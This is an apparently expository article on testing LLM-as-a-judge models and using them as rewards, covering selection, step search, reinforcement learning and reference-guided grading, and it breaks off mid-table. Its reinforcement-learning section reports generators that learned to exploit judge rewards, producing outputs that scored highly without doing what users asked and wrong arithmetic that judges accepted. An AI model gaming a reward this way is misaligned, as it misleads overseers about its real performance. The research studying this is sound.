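A fine-tuned judge and its base model should both judge the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the developer should count ties and unusable verdicts separately from wrong choices. If the fine-tuned judge gives more usable verdicts but is no more likely to pick the right answer when it chooses, it has learned only the format. If it picks the right answer more often, it has learned something about correctness or about a feature that happens to correlate with it. A judge that does worse than its base model, as M-Prometheus 7B did on English reasoning questions, has lost ability in training.

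The judge should also solve each problem without seeing any answers, to show whether its solving ability limits its judging. The overlap between the problems it solves and those it judges correctly matters more than the totals. Suppose a judge solves 60 of 100 problems and judges 70 correctly. If those 70 include 55 of the 60 it solved but only 15 of the 40 it didn't, its solving ability probably limits its judging, and giving it a known solution should help. If they include 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 40, it is right 70% of the time in both groups, and better solving alone may not improve its judging. A judge that often misjudges problems it can solve, as GPT-4o may have done in coding, isn't using its solving ability when it judges.

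If a judge does well when a strong generator is right and a weak one is wrong, badly when the weak one is right and the strong one is wrong, and somewhere in between when both answers come from the same generator, it is either responding to the source of the answer or making the same mistakes as the stronger model. Rewriting an answer in a plainer style without changing its reasoning can distinguish these explanations, because a verdict that changes after the rewrite depends on style.

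Xu and Gao's audit suggests that developers can also build a crude predictor, such as one that always picks the longer answer, and score the judge only on the pairs that the predictor gets wrong. A judge that relies on length will do badly on those pairs even if its overall accuracy is high.

To test whether a judge misses errors because of gaps in its training data, a developer can leave one subject out of training and compare the judge's accuracy on that subject with its accuracy on the others. The base model has to take the same test, since the held-out subject may be harder. If the judge's accuracy is 12 points lower on the held-out subject and the base model's is 4 points lower, about 8 points of the judge's drop come from leaving the subject out of training. If both are 12 points lower, the subject is harder to judge, and adding examples of it to the training data may do little unless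 the judge also becomes better at solving the problems.

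## Using a judge as the reward: selection, search and reinforcement learning

The tests described so far score a judge's verdicts on fixed sets of answers. A developer who uses the judge as a reward needs to know how much it improves the generator's output. Zhou and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, JETTS, to measure this. They ran ten fine-tuned judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the output of eight generators in maths, programming and instruction following. The judges picked the best of ten finished answers, guided solutions line by line, and wrote criticism for the generator to use.

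### Normalised helpfulness

One of the ten answers to each question is the greedy answer, which the generator writes by always taking the most likely next token. The other nine involve some randomness and are usually a little worse. The greedy answer needs no judge, so it serves as the baseline:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here h is normalised helpfulness, p_judge is the accuracy of the answers the judge picks, and p_greedy is the accuracy of the greedy answers. p_oracle is the best possible accuracy, which counts a question as solved if any of the ten answers is right. Suppose the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the judge's choices are right 58% of the time. Then h = (58 − 60) / (80 − 60) = −0.10. A perfect judge scores 1. A negative score means that using the judge to pick from ten answers gave lower accuracy than using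 a single greedy answer.

| Judge | Picking from ten answers | Step-level search |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Process reward model, 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

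Both Prometheus 2 models did better than random choice but worse than simply keeping the greedy answer. Even Skywork-Critic 70B closed less than a fifth of the gap between the greedy answer and the best of the ten. It beat the 8-billion-parameter version by a wide margin here, although the two differ by only about four points on RewardBench. In maths, judges about a tenth of the generator's size made the results worse on average.

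### Where judges helped and where they did harm

Nearly every judge helped most with instruction following and less with maths, and most judges lowered accuracy in code. The gain in instruction following depends heavily on how the answers are marked. The judges improved results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answer is better, but not, on average, on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys its instructions. With Llama 3.1 70B as the generator, Prometheus 2 7B raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 35.48% to 46.02% but lowered IFEval accuracy from 84.29% to 82.07%. GPT-4 wrote the training data for Prometheus, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from Prometheus and GPT-4 Turbo favouring similar answers.

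Prometheus 2 7B did worst on code. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming problems, it chose working programs for all six generators less often than random choice would have. For Llama 3.1 8B, its choices worked 26.23% of the time, compared with 28.03% for random choice and 31.67% for the greedy answer. The shortfall from random choice was never more than two percentage points, but a judge that guessed would be unlikely to fall short for all six generators. Prometheus may tend to choose programs with some feature that is slightly more common in faulty ones.

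Zhou and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge without further training. On average, it did better on code than fine-tuned judges of similar size, but worse on instruction following and maths. Two of those fine-tuned judges, SFR-Judge 8B and Skywork-Critic 8B, started from the same Llama model, which suggests that judge training made them better at judging instruction following and maths but worse at judging code. Choosing among DeepSeek-Coder's programs for MBPP+ problems, the prompted model picked a working program 65.87% of the time, compared with 61.11% for Skywork-Critic 8B and 58.73% for SFR-Judge 8B. But on BigCodeBench, with programs from Llama 3.1 8B, both fine-tuned judges did better.

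Zhou and colleagues rewrote SFR-Judge 8B's prompt to stress correct results and sound reasoning, but this didn't solve the problem. The judge's average helpfulness fell on every maths and code test, although none of the drops was statistically significant.

Small judges can now do much better on code. *JURIST* (2026) presents a reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the judge picked one of four programs written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Its choices solved 84.7% of the problems, compared with 76.0% for random choice and 87.0% for a perfect judge, so it closed 79% of the gap between random and perfect choice. This figure isn't a value of h, because it is measured from random choice rather than the greedy answer, but it does show that the harm in JETTS came from the judges of that time and isn't inherent in judging code.

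### Majority voting

For maths problems with a short final answer, a developer can skip the judge and count how many solutions reach each answer. If four of ten solutions end in 41, three in 31 and the rest in other numbers, majority voting picks 41. The right answer only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half of them.

No judge in JETTS reliably beat this method. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH. SFR-Judge 70B, from the same Salesforce research group as JETTS, was the strongest judge on this test.

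| Generator | Greedy answer | Prometheus 2 7B | SFR-Judge 70B | Majority vote | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.70% | 23.19% | 36.71% | 33.08% | 53.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.81% | 43.35% | 51.81% | 52.49% | 68.35% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.10% | 54.76% | 64.05% | 62.61% | 78.17% |

With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, majority voting closed 29% of the gap between the greedy answer's score and the best possible score. SFR-Judge 70B closed 42%, but it needed many calls to a model almost nine times the size of the generator. Its advantage disappeared when the generator was as large as the judge.

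Majority voting fails when the generator makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. A judge is most useful on these problems because it can pick out a correct solution that is in the minority. It is also useful for programs and proofs, which have no short answer to count. Newer judges recover more of these cases. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained FARE-20B, a 20-billion-parameter judge, on 2.5 million examples, with an emphasis on reasoning. When it chose among answers to MATH problems, it came close to the best possible score.

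### Ties and the cost of comparisons

Scoring from 1 to 5 produced many ties in JETTS because the judges gave many answers a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient gave all ten the same score. When correct and incorrect answers tie for the top score, a random pick among them may be right or wrong. Across the benchmark, this luck could move a judge's result from very poor to nearly the best possible.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that awards one point for each of five conditions the answer meets. With this prompt, the Prometheus models gave fewer answers the top score than other judges did, but their choices were no more accurate, so they were separating answers by something other than correctness.

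Comparing answers in pairs usually gave better results, but a round-robin of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues ran each one in both orders, so ten answers took 90 calls instead of ten. An answer earned a point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order. The answer with the most points won.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a knockout tournament to pick from many answers because it needs fewer comparisons than a round-robin. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so ten answers need only nine comparisons. But a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and the judge prefers it to any wrong answer 80% of the time. The correct answer wins all three rounds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. In a round-robin,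 it would win 5.6 of its seven comparisons on average and the wrong answers 3.2 each, so it could lose once or twice and still finish first.

### Step-level search

In step-level search, the judge ranks partial solutions after each new line, and the generator continues only the best ones. Zhou and colleagues told the judges that the answers might be unfinished and asked them to consider whether each was likely to lead to a correct solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.195 and beat every judge, including those ten times its size. It was trained to score individual steps, unlike the judges, which were trained on complete answers. It also beat most judges of similar size on code, although it was trained on maths.

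The search scores look too low beside the scores for picking from ten answers, because a maths search can branch into hundreds of solutions and the best possible score counts a problem as solved if any of them ends in the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, this raises the best possible score from 53.47% to 93.28%, so the same gain in accuracy gives a lower h. The process reward model's search reached 42.60% accuracy, compared with 36.71% when SFR-Judge 70B picked from ten finished answers. SFR-Judge 70B did slightly worse when it guided the search itself, reaching 34.14% despite the extra work.

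Zhou and colleagues then had the generator complete each partial solution before the judge saw it, because the judges had been trained on whole answers. This helped seven of the ten judges in maths, and in code it helped five and hurt five. Judges that were good at picking from finished answers tended to benefit, while weaker judges did better with partial solutions.

### Using the judge's criticism

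In the refinement test, a judge scored and criticised the generator's greedy answer, and the generator revised the answer up to nine times or replied that no revision was needed. The judge then picked the best version. Zhou and colleagues divided the performance of refinement by that of the greedy answer and by that of the judge's pick from ten independent answers, and reported the lower ratio. If refinement reaches 61%, the greedy answer 60% and the pick from ten 63%, the reported ratio is 61/63, or about 0.97.

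No judge scored above 1, so the written criticism never beat both of the simpler methods on average. Prometheus 2 7B scored 0.976 and SFR-Judge 70B scored 0.951, but this doesn't show that Prometheus writes better criticism, because SFR-Judge is much better at picking from ten answers and its refinement is therefore compared with a stronger baseline.

The researchers read more than 100 refinements to find out why the method failed. Some judges gave wrong answers high scores because the answers were easy to follow, so the generator was not prompted to correct them. Other judges criticized the style of correct answers, and the revision sometimes made a right answer wrong. Prometheus 2 7B was the best at prompting revisions, but those revisions brought no meaningful improvement.

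### Reinforcement learning without checkable answers

When a judge picks from ten answers, its errors can do only limited damage because the generator stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, and major developers now use judges for it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against rubrics during training instead of using a scalar reward model. Kimi K3's training uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament.

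Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general requests, including requests for essays, whose answers a program can't mark. Their standard for measuring quality was the score, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model from OpenAI, gave each answer. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first by imitating the large model's reasoning.

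Each judge then supplied the reward for training generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The generator wrote eight answers to each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The generator learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, so Liu and colleagues replaced the judge's whole-number score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that gives a 70% probability to a score of 7 and 30% to a score of 8 produces a reward of 7.3. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

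The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with what happened when the judge became the reward.

| Judge | Agreement | The generator's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
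| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.893 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the standard on existing answers didn't predict the result of training with it. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the standard slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the generators trained with it ended up with high scores from the judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting away from the original generator.

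Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The generator had learned to produce a kind of output that earned high scores without doing what the user asked. gpt-oss-120b also scored these outputs highly, even after its instructions were rewritten to warn against them. The same generator scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, and ranked above much stronger models. The reasoning judge had reproduced gpt-oss-120b's judgments closely enough to share its weaknesses, and GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer, didn't expose them.

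The problem also occurs where a program can check the answers. In Zhou's experiment, a small model learned to produce wrong arithmetic that it judged correct. When Zhou showed these errors to judges from other model families, a strict ensemble of three families still accepted 55% of them. Zhou also points out that the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the generator's error rate. The gap can be at most five points for a generator that is right 95% of the time, but up to 80 for one that is right 20% of the time, where Zhou observed a gap of 74.

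### What passes from the judge to the generator

Judges also reject correct answers, and a generator can learn from those errors too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs to test which of a judge's verdicts affect a model's answers to questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

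The rewards came from an answer key, from five small judges that saw no reference answer, or from better-informed graders such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each small judge returned the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the small judges accepted so many wrong answers that the generators learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds. The strictest accepted about 35% of the untrained generator's answers.

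Little of the graders' knowledge carried over to new questions. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained generator and had it abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least. On a scale of 0 to 100, training with the answer key did 0.8 points worse than this simple rule, and training with Sonnet did 0.3 points better. By following individual questions, they estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. When a wrong answer was rewarded, the effect was also mostly limited to that question.

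Llama's refusals spread much further when the judge rejected correct answers across a whole category. The training set contained 12 questions about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama answered correctly. A strict judge built on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, so it didn't lack knowledge of the subject, but it accepted only answers above about 98%. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, when asked questions outside the training set, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

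To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers.

| Rejected answers out of 12 | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the 12 answers rejected, Llama refused 9% of the former capitals in one run and 54% in the other. Still, each model refused more of them in every run with all 12 rejected than in any of its runs with none rejected. The generators hadn't forgotten the capitals. When the researchers prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused after training with the Qwen judge.

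Using a majority vote of five judges as the reward did not prevent refusals, because the judges rated the same answers as doubtful. Generators trained with this reward refused 85% or 95% of the former-capital questions, depending on the model.

### How an average hides the loss

Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 test questions, ten in each of ten subjects. One version refuses to answer two or three questions in every subject, 25 in all. Another refuses all ten in one subject and 15 across the other nine. Both answer 75% of the questions correctly and refuse 25%, but the second is useless in one subject.

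Yue and Vance found the same pattern. Per 100 new questions, generators trained with strict judges refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they knew, and those trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 26.6. But the judges' rejections were concentrated in particular categories.

Overall scores can look good while a model refuses many questions of one kind that it could answer. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored about as well overall as it had with the lenient threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused 42% of the questions about former capitals that it knew the answers to. A developer would see this only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

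Majority voting is an alternative here too. Yue and Vance rewarded the generator for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 untrained samples agreed on, or for abstaining if there was no such answer. This method needed no judge or labelled answers, and on average it scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. It cost only 9% to 11% of the former capitals. It did worse where the generator was often confidently wrong, so choosing the number of votes still requires some labelled questions. Using Sonnet as the judge scored two points higher, so a much stronger grader still had some value.

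### A judge reward in mathematics

Factual recall may be an unusually hard case for passing on knowledge, because learning the capital of one country doesn't reveal the capital of another, whereas learning to check a calculation can help with many problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths with their own 26-billion-parameter judge. Without seeing the reference answer, the judge estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers, adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 were correct.

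Training for 100 steps with the judge's reward raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the judge's reward, which worked about as well as the answer key on these problems.

The conditions favoured the judge. It was about 15 times the generator's size, and the generator already solved most of the test problems. Training was also short. In Liu and colleagues' much longer runs, exploitation sharply raised scores only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

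Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the generator only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1% with the judge as the reward and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge's probabilities were less reliable on the 1,758 training problems. On average, it gave the generator's answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

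## Grading against a reference answer

In reference-guided grading, a judge sees a reference answer beside the answer it grades. A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to tell whether an answer matches the reference. Developers already reward reasoning models by comparing their answers with reference answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules for this comparison, while those of Seed1.5-Thinking used a model.

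### How the comparison works

The reference answer is a solution produced without looking at the answers to be graded. It can come from a person, a stronger model, or the judge itself in a separate call. The judge then receives the question, the reference and the answer. In the basic version, described in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), it replies "true" or "false" with an explanation. In the arithmetic problem about Randy's pictures, the judge only has to compare the fluent reply's final number, 31, with the reference, 41, and doesn't have to redo the addition.

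Prompts differ in how much independent reasoning they allow the judge. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge to assess only the final answer, ignore the working and use no outside knowledge. The prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) has the judge solve the problem first, then compare its result with both the reference and the answer. This can help the judge detect a faulty reference, but it may also lead the judge to overrule a correct one.

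For tasks without a checkable answer, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that adding a reference to the prompt helps only modestly unless the judge also learns how to use it. With one of its prompts, RefEval, the judge picks which of two answers is closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user asked. With another, RefMatch, the judge picks only the answer more similar to the reference.

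When an answer makes several claims, the judge can check each one against the reference, or check whether the answer covers each claim in the reference. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared these methods with a general rubric on 200 ASQA questions, whose references contain several short answers. For each question, the judge graded a copy of the reference, which should count as fully supported, and a version missing half of the short answers, which should count as partly supported.

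| Judge | Check the answer's claims | General rubric | Check the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

An incomplete answer can be accurate as far as it goes, so a judge that checks only the answer's claims tends to overlook omissions. Checking the answer for each point in the reference reveals them, but uses 28–29% more tokens than the rubric. The test also favored this method by defining a good answer as a complete one. On common misconceptions, where the wrong answer contradicts the reference, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as the rubric. Checking claims also did slightly better than the rubric when Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard.

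### The first test, on ten maths questions

Zheng and colleagues proposed reference-guided grading for maths in 2023. They had noticed that GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, but was misled by the answers it was grading and misjudged them.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions. GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when it received, as a reference, its own solution from a separate call.

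Having GPT-4 solve the question first within the same prompt helped less because it often repeated the mistake in the answers it was reading. When it solved the question in a separate call, it couldn't see those answers. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is large, but with ten questions the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The count also leaves out right answers that GPT-4 rejected.

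### Prometheus without reference answers

Kim and colleagues designed Prometheus to grade with a reference answer, and the 7-billion-parameter version relied heavily on it. Training without reference answers lowered its correlation with the preset scores from 0.860 to 0.642 on rubrics it had seen in training, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing the written feedback lowered the correlation nearly as much. On new rubrics, removing the reference answers lowered the correlation from 0.847 to 0.626.

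The Prometheus paper suggests that a judge without a reference answer has to decide what matters in the question, estimate what a good answer would be, and assess the given answer against that estimate. A reference answer replaces the estimate, so the judge no longer has to solve the task.

Another possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the answers meant to earn a 5 in the training data, so an answer's resemblance to the reference may reveal its intended score. On Vicuna Bench, where the answers came from other chat models, removing the references lowered the correlation with GPT-4 from 0.457 to 0.349. Removing the rubrics lowered it almost as much, to 0.355. Few of the questions in either test have a single correct solution, so the ablation shows that references help with grading quality but provides little evidence about grading correctness.

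References also change the verdicts of stronger judges. *JudgeLM* (2023), which introduced the fine-tuned judge of that name, reports that GPT-4 scored most samples differently when given a reference, though this alone doesn't show that the new scores were better.

### Human references and the judge's own

To check a model's grading, researchers need experts' verdicts on the same answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a customer's accounts after nine months, and the solution is an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers from six models. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was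 wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

They measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

κ measures how much a judge and the experts agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If they agree on 85% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The table shows κ for picking the right answer from a pair, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

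| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
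| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A reference answer written by the judge itself helped only when the judge could already solve the question. Otherwise it had no effect or made grading worse, because the judge was comparing answers with its own mistake. Self-written references are therefore least useful on hard problems, where a judge most needs help. The method probably worked for Zheng and colleagues because they tested GPT-4 on school-level maths.

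Giving the judges human reference answers recovered most of the lost agreement. With a reference answer, Llama 3.3 judged questions it had got wrong almost as well as those it had got right. The main obstacle was therefore that the judges could not solve the problems themselves, at least for these prompted judges and questions. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references could outperform GPT-4o without them.

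A reference answer's correctness matters much more than whether a human wrote it. For questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges several kinds of reference. Average κ was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with human-verified GPT-4o answers, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference answer to a different question. It fell to 0.21 with a human reference that the researchers had altered to reach a wrong result. A subtly wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one, which the judges could apparently ignore.

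Developers can therefore have a strong model write the references, provided that someone checks them. The finance experts needed about an hour to create, clean and verify each question and solution. Skipping the check is risky even with a strong model. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Using a judge's own answers as references can also bias its grading. On average, the judges in the study were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, and giving them their own solutions as references widened the gap.

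### How much a reference is worth

Yan and colleagues measured the effect on a larger set of 1,000 reasoning questions from 41 sources. They had people check one right and one wrong answer for each question. The judge marks one answer at a time as correct or incorrect, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.80% | 80.15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
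| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 74.40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 62.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.25% | 75.00% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.15% | 44.50% |

For most of these judges, having a reference answer helped more than a large increase in size. Qwen3-4B with a reference scored 12 points higher than a model almost 60 times larger without one. But the judge still has to be able to compare an answer with the reference, and the smallest Llama did not improve when given one.

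Judges that compared answers with a reference more accurately were also more useful in training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter generator on maths problems, using different judges to supply the reward. Judges that did well on VerifyBench, such as Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, clearly improved the generator's results on other maths tests. Weaker judges could leave it worse than before, even though they also had the reference answers.

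### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge model can be given a reference answer and still grade from what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 prompted judges on factual questions in which they had replaced the correct reference with a false one. They wrote one answer to match the true reference and another to match the false one, and counted a verdict as right if it followed whichever reference the judge had received, so guessing would score 50%.

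The table shows results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Judges lost the most points when they rejected answers that matched the false reference. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference. GPT-4o did better, at 77.1%, when GPT-5 had made the false references plausible, but it still lost 22 points.

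Prompting didn't solve the problem. On the random SciQ swaps, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2 because it gave the model more chances to use its own knowledge. On the plausible swaps, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss a little.

Overruling a false reference can be reasonable. One of the random swaps gave a man who had never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and rejecting that answer arguably protects the user. Overruling is a more serious problem when the reference is right and what the judge learned in training is wrong or out of date.

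Lee and colleagues' results suggest that judges ignore references they disagree with less often than the headline losses in accuracy imply. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the true reference and replaced that reference with the judge's own answer. The judge's accuracy hardly changed, so it must have followed the true reference about as well as one it agreed with. The losses were also small for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to be sure of. Judges seem to follow a reference when they are unsure and to resist it when it contradicts something well known. This fits with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that human references led to large gains on questions the judges couldn't answer.

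Judges also rejected some of the altered references in that study, and in at least one case the judge identified the error and accepted a correct answer. But when a judge accepted an answer that conflicted with the reference, it had usually made a mistake, such as writing that the two agreed.

### When the judge follows a wrong reference

A judge that follows its references reliably, as GPT-5 did, passes on their errors. Suppose 80% of a generator's answers are right, 5% of the references are wrong, and the two are unrelated. The judge accepts a right answer only if the reference is right too:

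0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

The judge therefore correctly accepts only 76% of all answers and rejects another 4% that are right. It may also accept up to 1% that are wrong but match a wrong reference. At least 95% of its verdicts are still right, which would look excellent in a test of the judge. But a perfect generator could score no more than 95%, so differences between very good generators would be hard to see.

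When a question's reference answer is wrong, correct answers to it get no reward during training. The generator learns nothing from that question unless it sometimes produces the same wrong answer as the reference, in which case training makes that answer more likely.

Errors in the references and in the generator's answers are often related, because problems that are hard for the writer of the reference tend to be hard for the generator too. Suppose the generator gets every question with a wrong reference wrong, and makes the same mistake as the reference on half of them. The judge then accepts all the right answers, which are 80% of the total, and another 2.5% that are wrong. The generator appears more accurate than it is, and training rewards mistakes it already makes. Shared mistakes are most likely when the same model, or closely related models, wrote both the references and the answers.

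### Equivalent answers and alternative solutions

A correct answer may be written differently from the reference. One half can appear as 1/2 or 0.5, and x² − 1 is the same as (x − 1)(x + 1). Fixed rules handle only the forms their programmers anticipated. Math-verify, a widely used program for comparing mathematical answers, correctly judged 85.6% of VerifyBench's numerical answers but only 51.6% of those written in words.

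Models are more flexible, but they make the same kind of mistake. GPT-4o correctly graded 93.2% of all answers with a reference, but only 87.1% of those with several numerical values and 78.1% of those that were equations. Judges rejected correct lists because the values came in a different order, and correct expressions because the generator hadn't simplified them. For these answers, the judge has to do some mathematics even though it has the solution.

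Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers, on which five strong judges had split three to two. A judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, the share that are wrong. GPT-4o scored only 72.6%. The best judges, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B (which was trained to compare answers with references), both scored 87.9%. Even with a reference, some otherwise accurate judges are of little use on difficult cases.

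Both sets leave out proofs and open-ended questions, where references are least reliable. A proof question usually states the conclusion, so comparing the last line with the reference doesn't show whether the proof is valid. The judge has to follow the argument, and a valid proof may share no steps with the reference. An essay question has no single correct answer. A reference can show the judge what good work looks like, but a judge that looks for similarity, as in RefMatch, may mark down an original answer that is just as good.

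When nobody has solved a problem, a model has to supply the reference answer, and the developer can't check it against anything better. The judge is then in the same position as the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study that graded using their own faulty solutions.

### Right answers reached by faulty steps

A final answer can match a correct reference even when the reasoning behind it is unsound. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for every pair of functions f and g satisfying an equation. The correct answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. A small model tried two other pairs, which failed, and then produced the correct one without deriving it. It checked this pair only for n = 1 before generalizing to every n, and its argument that no other pair works contained a calculation error. A judge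 that compares only final answers would give this solution full marks.

Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for correct final answers.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
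|---|---|---|---|
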